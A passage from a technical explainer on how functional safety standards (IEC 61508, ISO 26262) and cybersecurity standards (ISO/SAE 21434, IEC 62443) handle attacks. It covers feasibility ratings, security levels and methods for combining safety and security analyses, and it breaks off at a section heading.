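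IEC ended up between the two. Ladkin withdrew from much of the work in December 2019 over the issue, and in 2022 described security as "essentially completely left out" of the committee draft. In the 2025 draft, IEC kept the duty to consider malevolent action in the hazard analysis, but stated that the standard sets no other requirements for it. The draft's scope called it "essential" to take protective measures throughout the lifecycle if an assessment finds a foreseeable security risk, but excluded precautions against unauthorised people, as in 1998. IEC's summary of the final draft, published in 2026, repeats that requirements on security are limited to hazard and risk analysis, and omits the sentence about essential measures.

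The final ballot on Parts 1, 2 and 3 closed on 13 November 2026. The summary of Part 3, which covers software, lists ten significant changes, none of which concerns security. Two days after the vote, a standards catalogue still listed all three parts as in development. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, so the 2010 edition remains current.

### The reasons for keeping security separate

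Electrical safety is a weak precedent for leaving security out of IEC 61508, although members of the task group who wanted it left out made the comparison. The standard does not cover electric shock, which has standards of its own, and they saw no reason to treat security differently. But the scope of IEC 61508 excludes shock because it is a hazard of the equipment itself. A controller that gives a technician a shock can still close a valve, whereas an attack can stop it from closing the valve, which is the failure the standard exists to prevent.

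A better reason for leaving detailed security analysis out of IEC 61508 is that security standards already exist. Banks (2019), in *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, understood why IEC would not want to write another, and nobody on the revision teams seems to have wanted that detail in IEC 61508. The details would also go out of date between editions. About 17 years will separate the second and third, and a list of attack techniques from 2010 would be of little use to a plant today.

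But if a safety standard refers its readers to other documents for security, those documents need to suit them. IEC 61508 is for every industry, but IEC 62443 is for industrial plants. A rail specialist told Ladkin that railways cannot fence off and patrol their equipment, because signalling processors stand beside the track where anybody can reach them. Thomas (2019), in the same discussion as Banks, accepted that a safety standard could stop at requiring developers to deal with security hazards. Developers and assessors would still have to find an approved way to do so.

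Ladkin (2019) suspected less respectable motives, saying that some large companies insisted on a clear separation in the standard because their own safety and security departments were separate. Ladkin later added that every large company was manoeuvring around questions of liability. This account comes from one participant whose proposal lost, but it fits the result. The standard requires analysts to consider an attack but assigns nobody the job of stopping it.

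### ISO 26262

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, has followed a similar path. The first edition, in 2011, dealt with hazards from malfunctioning electronics and set no requirements on security. The second, in 2018, requires organisations to maintain effective communication channels between functional safety, cybersecurity and other disciplines that affect safety. Part 2, on management, contains this requirement and an annex of non-binding guidance on what the teams might tell each other. For example, if the security team discovers that a radio message can reach the steering, it should tell the safety team. Banks, who had worked on ISO 26262 but not on this text, thought ISO was right to require people to consider security while "going no deeper".

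Communication matters because the safety team's ratings can understate the risk of an attack. ISO derives the ASIL from how severe the harm would be, how well the driver could control the situation, and exposure, which is how much of the time the car is in a situation where the failure would do harm. A steering fault that no driver could control and that is likely to kill receives ASIL B if it is dangerous only on a type of road where cars spend less than 1% of their time, but ASIL D if it is dangerous in a situation that takes up more than 10% of driving time. The first rating is two levels lower because the situation is rare, but an attacker who can follow the car's position can wait until it reaches that type of road.

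The third edition will keep the same scope, judging by the working draft of Part 1, on which comments closed in March 2026. The draft again covers only hazards from the malfunctioning behaviour of safety-related electronics. *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), by the consultancy Omnex, lists five gaps for the committees to address, including the validation of machine learning and the handover between car and driver, but not security. Omnex expected a draft international standard in late 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. ISO opened the ballot on a draft of Part 5 in October 2026, so at least that part is about a year ahead of this timetable. Detailed security requirements for cars remain in ISO/SAE 21434, a separate standard from 2021.

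## How ISO/SAE 21434 and IEC 62443 rate attacks

The gas vessel calculation did not give a value for *a*, the number of successful attacks per year. Security standards do not require one. Car makers who follow ISO/SAE 21434 rate how easily somebody could carry out an attack, and plant operators who follow IEC 62443 decide what kind of attacker their protection has to stop.

### The Jeep and the rules that followed

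In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. The car's entertainment unit accepted commands from the network without a password. The unit could not send messages to the engine or brakes, so Miller and Valasek used it to load new software onto a neighbouring chip that could. Through that chip they sent messages that cut the transmission at motorway speed and later, in a car park, disabled the brakes. Within days, the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

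No part of the Jeep had worn out or broken, so the attack would not have changed any of the hardware metrics in ISO 26262. SAE International, an engineering association that writes standards for vehicles, published a cybersecurity guidebook, J3061, in January 2016 and began work on a full standard with ISO the same year. That standard, ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*, replaced the guidebook in August 2021. PAS 11281, British guidance on how security affects safety in connected vehicles, came out between the two. ISO/SAE 21434 covers a car's electronics from concept to decommissioning and does not prescribe particular technologies.

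ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but UN Regulation 155 is law in the countries that apply it. A manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cybersecurity, including a risk assessment of the vehicle, before it can get a new type of car approved. In the European Union, this has applied to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to every newly registered vehicle since July 2024 (Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci, *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*). According to Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434*, the UN's guidance treats compliance with the standard as a good way to show at least partial compliance with the regulation.

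### Threat analysis and risk assessment

The central procedure in ISO/SAE 21434 is the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). It corresponds to the hazard analysis in ISO 26262, but covers harm that somebody intends. For a car's brakes, it would go like this:

1. The analysts list the assets, meaning things worth protecting, and the property of each that matters. One asset is the stream of messages on the car's internal network. Its important property is integrity, which means that nobody can forge or alter a message.
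2. They describe damage scenarios, the harm to road users if an asset loses such a property. Here, the car brakes hard in fast traffic without the driver's command, and the car behind hits it.
3. They describe threat scenarios, the ways in which the loss could come about. An attacker could send a forged braking command.
4. They rate the impact of each damage scenario as severe, major, moderate or negligible in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. The safety rating comes from ISO 26262. Sudden braking in fast traffic could kill, so it is severe.
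5. They work out attack paths, the sequences of actions that would bring about a threat scenario. One path runs from the phone network to the navigation unit, then through the gateway (the unit that passes messages between the car's networks) to the brake controller.
6. They rate the feasibility of each path as high, medium, low or very low. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the easiest usually sets the rating.
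7. They combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
8. They decide on a treatment, which is to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. To reduce it, they might put a firewall between the gateway and the brakes.

Dantas, Nigam and Ruess (2020), in *Security Engineering for ISO 21434*, go through the same steps for the standard's own example, a headlamp. They rate losing the headlights at night as major for safety and operation, and negligible for finances and privacy.

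ISO/SAE lets each company choose how to calculate the risk value, but offers this matrix as an example:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The standard does not set the risk value at which a company must act. Costantino and colleagues list this as a limitation because two companies could treat the same risk differently and both comply. Breier and Hou (2026) write in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* that, in their experience, companies commonly reduce risks rated 3 or higher.

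The results go into a cybersecurity case, which ISO/SAE 21434 defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risks are not unreasonable. It is the counterpart of the safety case.

### Three ways to rate feasibility

An annex to the standard gives three example methods for step 6. The simplest rates an attack only by how close the attacker has to get. An attack over a long-distance network rates high, one from nearby (over Bluetooth, for instance) medium, one that needs local access low, and one that needs physical contact very low. The braking attack comes in over the phone network, so it rates high.

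The second method borrows a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank software flaws:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V depends on the attacker's distance, C on the complexity of the attack, P on the privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and U on whether a user has to do something. For a complex attack over a network that needs no account and no action by the driver, E = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 2.2. This is medium in the standard's example bands.

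The third method, based on attack potential, adds up points for what the attacker needs. Breier and Hou reproduce the annex's example values:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
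| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

More points mean a harder attack. A total of up to 13 gives a feasibility rating of high, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

Suppose an expert would need five months to develop the braking attack. The expert learns how the units work by taking apart some from a scrapyard, which requires no secret information. The phone network gives access to the car at any time, but studying the units requires specialised laboratory equipment. The total is 17 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 27, which is a very low rating. The three methods therefore give the same attack ratings of high, medium and very low.

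The first two methods give the lowest rating to every attack that needs physical access, whether the car has an unlocked debug port (a connector that lets engineers read a chip's memory) or a well-protected chip. This is because the largest possible E for such an attack is 0.91, below the limit of 1.05 for "very low", as Breier and Hou show. They examined ten published attacks on car components, all of which involved physical access to a unit. In one from 2016, researchers used standard programming tools to read master keys out of one manufacturer group's control units. The researchers needed physical access only once, to equipment they owned, and could then clone the remote control of another person's car after recording a single radio signal.

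### The same car with two ratings

Now suppose somebody publishes a working tool for the braking attack. The next attacker only has to download it and run it from a laptop:

| Factor | First attacker | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | five months: 17 | an afternoon: 0 |
| Expertise | expert: 6 | proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | public: 0 | public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited: 0 | unlimited: 0 |
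| Equipment | specialised: 4 | standard: 0 |
| Total | 27, very low | 3, high |

Because the impact is severe, the risk value rises from 2 to 5. A company that acts on values of 3 and above would have accepted the risk before publication but would now have to deal with it urgently in every car of that model.

The publication changed nothing in the car, so if the brake controller's hardware had a failure rate of 8 FIT before, it still does. When engineers revise failure rates after field returns come in, they are correcting a mistake about the parts. The rating of 27 points may have been correct when it was made, but it became out of date because people outside the company learned something.

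A feasibility rating also does not give a frequency. ISO/SAE 21434 defines attack feasibility as the ease of successfully carrying out an attack, and people may ignore an easy attack for years because they gain nothing from it. A rating of "high" therefore cannot give the missing value a.

### Assurance levels and targeted feasibility

An ASIL governs both working methods and hardware failure targets. The car industry is developing a separate concept for each in security.

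The cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) grades the rigour of the work, much as systematic capability does in IEC 61508. An annex to ISO/SAE 21434 introduced it with four levels, but a draft of the follow-up document has three, called basic, intermediate and advanced, according to *Overview of PAS 8475* (Lightman, 2025). Higher levels call for more activities, greater depth and more independent checking. *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) explains that analysts set the CAL of each cybersecurity goal from its impact and the attack vector (how far away the attacker can be). The requirements under that goal inherit its CAL, and developers build each control unit to the highest CAL among its requirements.

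Targeted attack feasibility (TAF) specifies how strong a protection has to be by setting the feasibility rating that an attack path should have once the protection is in place. In Lightman's example, a car maker buys a component that will sit behind a secure gateway and gives the supplier "TAF 1" for the communication path, which means the protection must reduce feasibility to medium. The car maker does not have to show the supplier the rest of the design.

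| | ASIL | CAL | TAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set from | severity, exposure, controllability | impact, attack vector | the rating wanted after protection |
| Governs | working methods and hardware targets | working methods | strength of protection |
| Has a numerical failure target | yes, for hardware at the higher levels | no | no |

TAF is the closest thing in car security to ASIL D's 10 FIT limit, but a component that meets a target of "low" on delivery can miss it after someone publishes an attack tool. The CAL is designed to be more stable. Lightman says it should be based on stable factors instead of risk, which can change over time. The braking attack comes over a network and has a severe impact, so its CAL is the annex's strictest level both before and after the tool appears.

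Basing the CAL on the attack vector has a drawback, though. Breier and Hou point out that physical attacks in the annex's example never get more than CAL 2, even when the impact is severe. An unlocked debug port that exposes a key shared by every car of a model would therefore get one of the two lowest levels.

A high ASIL does not guarantee protection against deliberate faults. Breier and Hou cite tests in which researchers induced faults in microcontrollers certified to ASIL D. These chips run the same program on two processor cores and compare the results. This protects well against a random fault in one core, but the researchers chose when and how to disturb the chip.

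The CAL and ASIL scales might line up closely in their rules for independent assessment. *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2025) proposes the same rule for CAL 3 that ISO 26262 sets for ASIL D: the assessor must be independent of the developers' department in management, resources and authority to release the product. At CAL 2, the assessor would need to come from outside the developers' team, as at ASIL C. Wooderson also notes that the levels are hard to define. A mathematical proof may suit a chip but not a whole vehicle, so one definition of "more rigour" does not work for every company in the supply chain.

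ISO/SAE PAS 8475, which will set out both concepts, has been in preparation since November 2022. In December 2025 Wooderson expected it to be published in the first quarter of 2026, but ISO's draft is dated July 2026. Breier and Hou described the document in October as still under publication. Wooderson and Lightman both expected TAF to appear only in an informative annex, so companies would not have to use it.

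Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, expected work on the second edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years. The committee has decided to keep the scope and structure, add guidance on doing a TARA with incomplete information, and include at least two worked examples so that nobody treats a single one as a blueprint.

### Security levels in IEC 62443

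IEC 62443, the series of standards for industrial control systems, starts from the attacker. Its security levels describe who the protection should be able to stop:

| Security level | Protection against |
|---|---|
| SL 1 | casual or accidental violations |
| SL 2 | deliberate attack by simple means, with low resources, generic skills and low motivation |
| SL 3 | deliberate attack by sophisticated means, with moderate resources, skills specific to control systems and moderate motivation |
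| SL 4 | as SL 3, but with extended resources and high motivation |

An operator divides the plant into zones of equipment that need similar protection, identifies the conduits, or communication links, between them, and sets a target level for each zone. At the gas plant, the two shutdown controllers and the computer that engineers use to program them might form one zone with a target of SL 3, while the office network has a target of SL 1. Manufacturers state a capability level for their products, which is the level a product can support if the buyer configures it properly. The achieved level is what the installed zone provides. A controller with a capability of SL 3 does not give the zone SL 3 if somebody leaves a default password in place.

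Each security level (SL) has technical requirements under seven headings, including access control, system integrity and restricted data flow. SL 1 requires the system to identify and authenticate people who log in. SL 2 requires it to identify each person uniquely, which rules out an account shared by a whole shift. At SL 3, anyone who connects from an untrusted network must also use a second proof of identity, such as a code from a token, and SL 4 extends this to all networks.

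SL numbers resemble SIL numbers, but the two scales are unrelated. A SIL limits how often a function may fail dangerously, while an SL sets no numerical limit on how often attacks may succeed. An operator who has met every SL 3 requirement can reasonably expect the plant to be harder to attack than at SL 2, but cannot say how often an attacker with moderate resources would get in.

IEC 62443's security levels include the attacker's motivation, which the attack-potential points leave out. This helps an operator choose a target level, since a petrochemical plant attracts more determined attackers than a bakery. The levels can still become outdated, because an attack that takes specialist skills one year may take only generic skills the next if somebody packages it as a tool. The plant then still meets every SL 3 requirement, but more people can carry out the attacks those requirements were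 meant to prevent.

### Scores that depend on the scale and the rater

Attack-potential points rank difficulties, but adding them together also assumes that equal points mean equal difficulty. An attack gets three points if it requires a proficient attacker instead of a layman, and also three if it requires restricted instead of public information. There is no evidence that these two requirements are equally hard to meet, or that an attack with 26 points is twice as hard as one with 13.

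The time scale has an especially large step, from 4 for an attack that takes up to a month to 17 for one that takes up to six months. If one analyst thinks the first braking attack would take four weeks and another thinks six, their totals are 14 and 27. The first rates the attack's feasibility medium and the second very low, so the risk value is 4 or 2. Few people can predict to within two weeks how long it will take to break into a system for the first time.

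Small differences also matter near the limits of the bands. Dantas and colleagues took the hardest value of each factor along the headlamp attack path: an expert, 14 days, restricted information, standard equipment and unlimited access. Under the published standard's points, these add up to 13, the highest total still rated as high feasibility. Rating the access "easy" instead of "unlimited" would lower the feasibility to medium and the risk value from 4 to 3.

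Some companies use HEAVENS, an older method that leaves out time and scores the other four factors from 0 to 3. The first braking attack would score 2 for expertise and 1 for equipment, for a total of 3, which means a high threat level. The same attack received the lowest rating under the ISO/SAE 21434 point system.

*A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, 2025) compares the two methods over all 256 combinations of the four factors they share. The methods agreed in 189 combinations and never differed by more than one level. But the researchers had to fill in the missing time score, and they set it at half the sum of the other four, which gives the braking attack 5 points instead of 17. Their comparison therefore could not show what happens when an attack takes much longer than its other scores suggest.

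Raters also disagree about the factors themselves. A 2022 supplier-industry paper by Greiner and colleagues, cited by Breier and Hou, found that analysts understood "window of opportunity" very differently and that the results often did not reflect reality. *WOLVES* (Kamtam, Lu and colleagues, 2025) estimates this factor by simulation to avoid relying on expert judgement. *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013) reports an experiment outside the car industry in which 39 experts ranked a set of attacks. They showed some agreement, but a single expert might have given one of the attacks any of the ten possible ranks.

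Severity and exposure ratings in ISO 26262 depend on judgement, as attack ratings do, but part of an ASIL assessment can be checked against accident statistics and driving data. No such record exists for an attack that nobody has carried out, and raters who agree may share the same mistake.

### Ratings that age

UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments current. Grimm and colleagues, drawing on projects and discussions with practitioners in at least seven automotive companies, found that ISO/SAE 21434 gives little help with this. The standard applies the TARA in the concept phase and mentions only in a side note that analysts can update threat scenarios later. Suppliers and car makers also hold different parts of the assessment, and Grimm and colleagues knew of no common format for exchanging them. If a researcher breaks a chip's security, the supplier may know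 which units contain the chip, while only the car maker knows what those units control.

Because cars can stay in service for well over a decade, Breier and Hou propose rating an attack from the start as if the attacker were following a published procedure, unless evidence shows that each attacker would have to repeat the difficult part. In one of their examples, an attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a control unit skip the check on its software. The attack scores 27 (very low feasibility) for the first attacker. Among those who follow the published procedure, it scores 11 (high) for the car's owner, 15 (medium) for a workshop employee and 21 (low) for a stranger with little time near the car.

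They would also assume that a design cannot resist such an attack until somebody produces evidence that it can. This is a sensible default for a car that will be on the road in 2040, but it may be too strict. All ten attacks they used to check their method had succeeded, so, as they acknowledge, the check could not show how often the method would require tests of designs that are already good enough.

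AI tools could reduce the time and expertise an attack needs, even if nobody publishes an exploit for that particular car. In August 2025, in the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems that combined language models with conventional testing tools found 54 planted vulnerabilities in open-source software. They also found 18 that the organisers had not planted, and the average cost was about $152 per task. The systems had the source code, which somebody attacking a car's navigation unit may not have, so the result doesn't directly measure how long the braking attack would take.

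Suppose such AI tools worked as well on car software, so that a proficient programmer using one could do in three weeks what took the expert five months, still with the specialised equipment. The total would fall from 27 to 4 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 11, and the rating would rise from very low to high. Even if an expert were still needed, the shorter time alone would lower the total to 14, or medium. Analysts who give a new car's attack paths 17 points for time are therefore also predicting how good such tools will be over the car's lifetime.

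## Combining safety and security work on one system

The gas plant now has two sets of documents about one shutdown system. The safety engineers have a failure calculation and the records of a SIL 3 development process. The security engineers have a target of SL 3 and a list of attacks, each rated by difficulty. A decision by either team can invalidate the other's conclusions, so somebody has to decide how to combine the two kinds of work. The introduction to IEC's technical report *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (IEC TR 63069, 2019) raises the question of whether companies should manage safety and security in cooperation, as one integrated activity, or separately.

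Companies can combine safety and security work in roughly three ways. Two teams can work separately and exchange findings at agreed points. The security team can build a protected environment for the system, so that the safety engineers can assume nobody will attack it there. Or they can write one analysis and one argument that cover both accidents and attacks.

### Two teams and an interface

Most standards assume that separate teams handle safety and security. In the process industries, the security risk assessment that IEC 61511 has required since 2016 connects the two teams' work. According to Processing Magazine's *Silent failure* (2026), companies commonly leave this assessment to the IT department, and security weaknesses rarely appear in their hazard studies.

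*Safe and Secure by design* (Oliveira, 2024) describes a likely case in which an integrator builds a control system in the traditional way, hears that "it needs to be secure", and adds the cheapest firewall, which comes with a certificate for some security level. Perhaps nobody has switched on the necessary features. The functional safety assessment may not cover the security level, and there may be nobody responsible for updating the firewall as threats change. Oliveira, of the testing company DEKRA, calls such a device a "ghost barrier".

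Aviation has a more detailed interface, set out in DO-326A, which RTCA, a US standards body for aircraft electronics, published in 2014. The EU's aviation regulator has accepted it as a way to meet its cybersecurity rules since 2021. Safety engineers first classify how badly each failure could affect the aircraft. Security engineers then look for ways to cause the same failures through the aircraft's electronic connections, and decide whether the protection is strong enough for a failure of that severity. The safety engineers then check whether any protection added could itself cause a dangerous failure. An accidental failure that would destroy an airliner must happen no more than around once per billion flight hours, while security engineers use a qualitative scale for an attack with the same result. The standard does not cover physical attacks or radio jamming.

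For factory machines, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (IEC TS 63074, 2023) selects the parts of IEC 62443 that matter to safety controls, such as identifying users and restricting data flow. It covers malicious action but not rewiring or physical bypasses, such as taping down a guard switch, which other standards address. IEC 62061, the main standard for these controls, does not cover specific security measures. Its March 2026 edition still refers readers to the 2019 report that IEC TS 63074 replaced.

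An interface between the safety and security teams works only if each team recognises what the other needs to know. At the gas plant, the safety engineers know that a maintenance command can freeze the sensor reading, and the security engineers know that any computer on the network can send commands. Someone has to know both facts to see that any computer on the network could freeze the reading.

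### A security environment around the safety system

IEC TR 63069 explains how to use IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. Its central idea is the security environment, an area in which "all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". Security engineers establish this environment, and safety engineers assume it works when they analyze risk.

The expected number of bursts per year at the gas vessel was 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ + a, where a is the number of successful attacks. Assuming a working security environment means setting a to zero. This is practical because few people are experts in both safety and security, and because the safety engineers need not revise their figure of one burst in 220,000 years each time somebody finds a vulnerability. But the figure is valid only while the security environment works. In the Triton attack on a Saudi plant, for example, part of the protection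 was a key switch that was in the wrong position.

Ladkin, in *IEC 63069, and Cybersecurity in IEC 61508*, had no objection to recommending effective countermeasures, but found "a lot wrong" with assuming that they are in place while evaluating a safety function. Thomas, in *IEC TR 63069* (2019), wrote that the concept of a security environment does not help anyone to build one or prove that they have one, and that he could as easily define a "magic money tree". In 2020 he called the report a misleading guide.

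Ladkin (2019) also thought the committee had ignored countermeasures that themselves harm safety. The published report has a clause on trade-offs, but its definition of the environment still assumes the countermeasures work. CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, adopted the report in 2020 and, in a review that ended in February 2026, decided to confirm it.

The idea is easier to defend if the plant has to demonstrate that the environment is secure. The safety case would then list each countermeasure it relies on, such as the key switch, along with who checks it and how often. *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025), a guide from the British Standards Institution (BSI), identifies as doubtful the assumption that defending the network is enough to protect the safety functions.

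### Adding attack to a safety argument

"Security-informed safety" means taking attacks into account when managing safety risks. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, start from an existing safety case and go through its claims one by one, asking what changes if somebody is trying to make each claim false. Their example is an outline safety case for a device such as a smart sensor or an infusion pump. Applied to the plant's controller, it would look like this:

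| Claim in the safety case | What attack changes |
|---|---|
| The controller will keep working throughout its life | Attackers improve, so the argument must cover detecting and responding to attacks, and the planned life may have to be shorter |
| The plant has configured it correctly | The plant must also control who can change the configuration |
| The staff know how to use it | Training must include security |
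| The delivered unit is equivalent to the one the assessors examined | Somebody may have tampered with it on the way |
| The developers have dealt with its weaknesses | A malicious development tool could insert code or hide findings |
| Its safety functions are correct | Added security functions must not delay or block them |

Bloomfield and colleagues add the claim that the system keeps confidential any information that would help an attacker, which safety engineers rarely have to consider. They also add the claim that the device does not make attacks on itself or other systems easier.

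The hazard is unchanged, since the vessel can still burst, but its likelihood is different. The claim that two channels are better than one now also needs evidence that one exploit can't disable both controllers.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose an eight-step risk assessment to find such gaps. Analysts set the scope, identify threats, adapt their system models to those threats, and do a preliminary risk analysis. Then they work out specific attack scenarios, analyse the ones with the largest consequences, review the defences and their own uncertainty, and report. Developing the safety case in parallel lets analysts revise its claims in response to each finding while the design can still change. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that it will be hard to show that security risks are as low as reasonably practicable, the usual British test for safety.

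BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (PAS 11281, 2018) turned this approach into a code of practice for connected vehicles. Bloomfield and Stroud were among its technical authors. BSI suggests designing a system to withstand attackers up to a stated capability, and relying on resilience and incident management against stronger ones. It describes a five-level scale of attacker capability from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. An attacker at level 4 can spend several person-weeks on a system and use every publicly available tool. One at level 5, such as a hostile state, can spend several person-years and develop new attacks for the purpose.

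The gas plant's safety case could then include the claims that random hardware failures burst the vessel about once in 220,000 years and that a level 4 attacker can't disable both channels. The failure calculation supports the first claim, while design analysis and attempted break-ins support the second. Combining the two into one frequency would still require a value for a. The second claim also needs review whenever new attack tools appear.

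BSI released a revised edition of PAS 11281 on 7 April 2026. It covers cyber and physical security risks and aligns the code with BSI's other standards for self-driving vehicles. In June 2025, Stroud described the update process to a working group of IFIP, an international computing federation, in slides titled *PAS 11281*. He also compared the 2018 code with ISO/SAE 21434. The 2018 code covers only safety, but it extends beyond the vehicle to roadside equipment, repair workshops and online services. It also recommends specific protections, which ISO/SAE 21434 does not. A proposed interpretation of UN Regulation 155 named the code as one that manufacturers could use when considering safety and security together.

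### Conflicts between safety and security measures

A combined argument reveals measures that help safety but harm security, or the reverse. Software patches are the most common source of these conflicts. If someone publishes the attack based on the double-alarm bug, the controller's manufacturer can release a patch within days. But the SC 3 claim covers only the exact version in the safety manual, so the patched version needs reassessment before the claim covers it.

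Suppose this takes a year. If the plant installs the patch at once, there may be a 1 in 200 chance that it contains a new fault that disables the shutdown until the reassessment finds it. With one blocked outlet every ten years, this adds

0.1 × 1/200 = 1/2,000

to the expected number of bursts in that year. Waiting is therefore more dangerous if the chance of a successful attack during the year is above 1 in 2,000, which seems likely once the method is public. A few days on a test rig would tilt the balance further towards patching. The plant could also disconnect the controllers from the network until the reassessment is complete, and have operators walk to the panel to acknowledge alarms. BSI recommends having enough people available to update safety cases, so that reviews don't hold up patches unduly.

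Access controls can block people who need access. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords to slow down attackers who guess. In an emergency, this rule can lock out an operator who mistypes under stress, and an attacker can lock the account beforehand by entering wrong passwords on purpose. IEC 62443 therefore does not allow lockouts, even temporary ones, on accounts that people need for essential functions. An emergency button that needs no login is simpler, but the plant then has to control who enters the room. A door lock that stays locked when it fails would keep intruders out, but it would also trap staff in a fire.

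Whatever the plant decides, it should record the conflict, its decision and the reason, as recommended by the *Rail Code of Practice for Security-Informed Safety* from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA). Otherwise, a security auditor who finds the account without a lockout five years later may add one, unaware that it was left out on purpose.

Cryptography can slow down safety messages. A braking command has little need for encryption, which hides a message's contents, but the brakes must be able to verify who sent it. The usual network inside a car carries at most 8 bytes of data per message, and a typical digital signature is 64 bytes long, so signing one full message would take eight more. If full messages used 40% of the network's capacity, signing all of them would raise the demand to 360%.

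A less demanding solution is a message authentication code, a short checksum that only holders of a secret key can compute. Half of the 8 bytes could carry the code, leaving 4 for data. A random guess would have a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of succeeding, so an attacker sending 1,000 guesses a second would need about 25 days on average. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess, 2018) points out that such a code also detects accidental corruption. It can replace the ordinary checksum that safety engineers would have added, which frees some space.

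A system that shuts down when in doubt lets an attacker stop the plant at will. The cut-off for missing readings described earlier keeps the double-alarm attack from bursting the vessel, but the attack still stops production. In the failure calculation, a needless shutdown counts as a safe failure. But if the plant trips every week, the staff will be tempted to bypass the shutdown system, which would leave the vessel unprotected.

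Stopping a vehicle may not be safe. The University of York's *Impact of security on safety* gives the example of false data that triggers an emergency brake in the middle of a junction. BSI similarly notes that an intrusion detector that finds suspicious messages can't simply disable a car travelling at speed.

Part of the answer is how the channels vote. An attacker needs to control this many of them:

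| Arrangement | To force a shutdown | To prevent a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two channels can shut the valve | 1 | 2 |
| Both of two channels must agree | 2 | 1 |
| Two of three channels must agree | 2 | 2 |

The gas plant uses the first arrangement, which is the best at preventing a burst but also the easiest for an attacker to trip on purpose. Voting among three channels resists both attacks, but only if the controllers differ enough that the attacker needs more than one exploit.

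### Fault trees joined with attack trees

Several methods look for accidents and attacks in one analysis. Many of them build on the fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An attack tree does the same for an attacker's goal. For the two-channel vessel, joining them takes five steps:

1. The safety engineers draw the fault tree for a burst and list its minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that cause it. Leaving aside common causes, each one consists of a blocked outlet and one failed device in each channel. There are three devices per channel, so there are nine such sets of three events.
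2. The security engineers ask of each event whether an attacker could bring it about. Where the answer is yes, they attach an attack tree that shows how.
3. Both teams look for attack steps that appear in more than one place. Taking over an operator's computer appears three times, because it lets the attacker close the outlet and blind each controller.
4. They work out the cut sets again. The takeover is now a cut set by itself, so one event can burst a vessel that previously needed three.
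5. They give the sets that contain only random failures a probability, and the sets that contain only attack steps a feasibility rating. Mixed sets get both.

The team can then test changes to the design. For example, if the controllers could send data to the network but not receive any, the takeover would still close the outlet, but the attacker would also have to reach the controllers in person, so the smallest attack would need two steps instead of one.

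Nigam and colleagues point out that security testers can use cut sets to choose targets, starting with any event that causes a disaster alone. They also warn that a quantitative safety argument based on fault probabilities no longer makes sense once it has to include attacks, and they list this among the unsolved problems. To bring security findings back into a safety case, they count the reasons for doubt and how many of them the developers have ruled out. In their example the developers have ruled out 25 of 60, or 42%. If a security review added ten unresolved attacks, the share would fall to 36%. The share should fall, but the size of the fall means little, because a missing signature counts as much as an exploit that disables both channels.

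A fault tree covers only the event at its top, so a tree for a burst vessel would not show an attacker shutting the plant down every week. In STPA-Sec, which William Young and Nancy Leveson developed from a safety method called STPA, analysts list the losses they want to avoid, including lost production. They then diagram how the system is controlled, showing who gives commands to what and what information comes back. For each command, they ask when it would do harm if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time. They then look for both accidental and deliberate causes of these harmful cases.

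For the command "shut the valve", STPA-Sec quickly finds both the missing shutdown and the needless one. It would probably also lead analysts to ask who may send the maintenance command. But it does not produce cut sets or probabilities, so it doesn't show that one takeover can have the same effect as three independent failures. Analysts with enough time could use STPA-Sec to find the unwanted events and then joined trees to analyse the worst of them.

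Software can do some of the checking. Dantas and Nigam (2021), in *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns*, describe common protections, such as firewalls and redundant channels, in a form that a logic program can analyze. Their tool suggests where a protection would help and reports its side effects on the other discipline, such as a firewall that might block safety messages on a link. They demonstrate it on the headlamp system from ISO/SAE 21434. The tool finds only the kinds of conflict covered by its written rules, so it would miss the operator locked out of an account without a rule for that case.

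### Requirements in EU law

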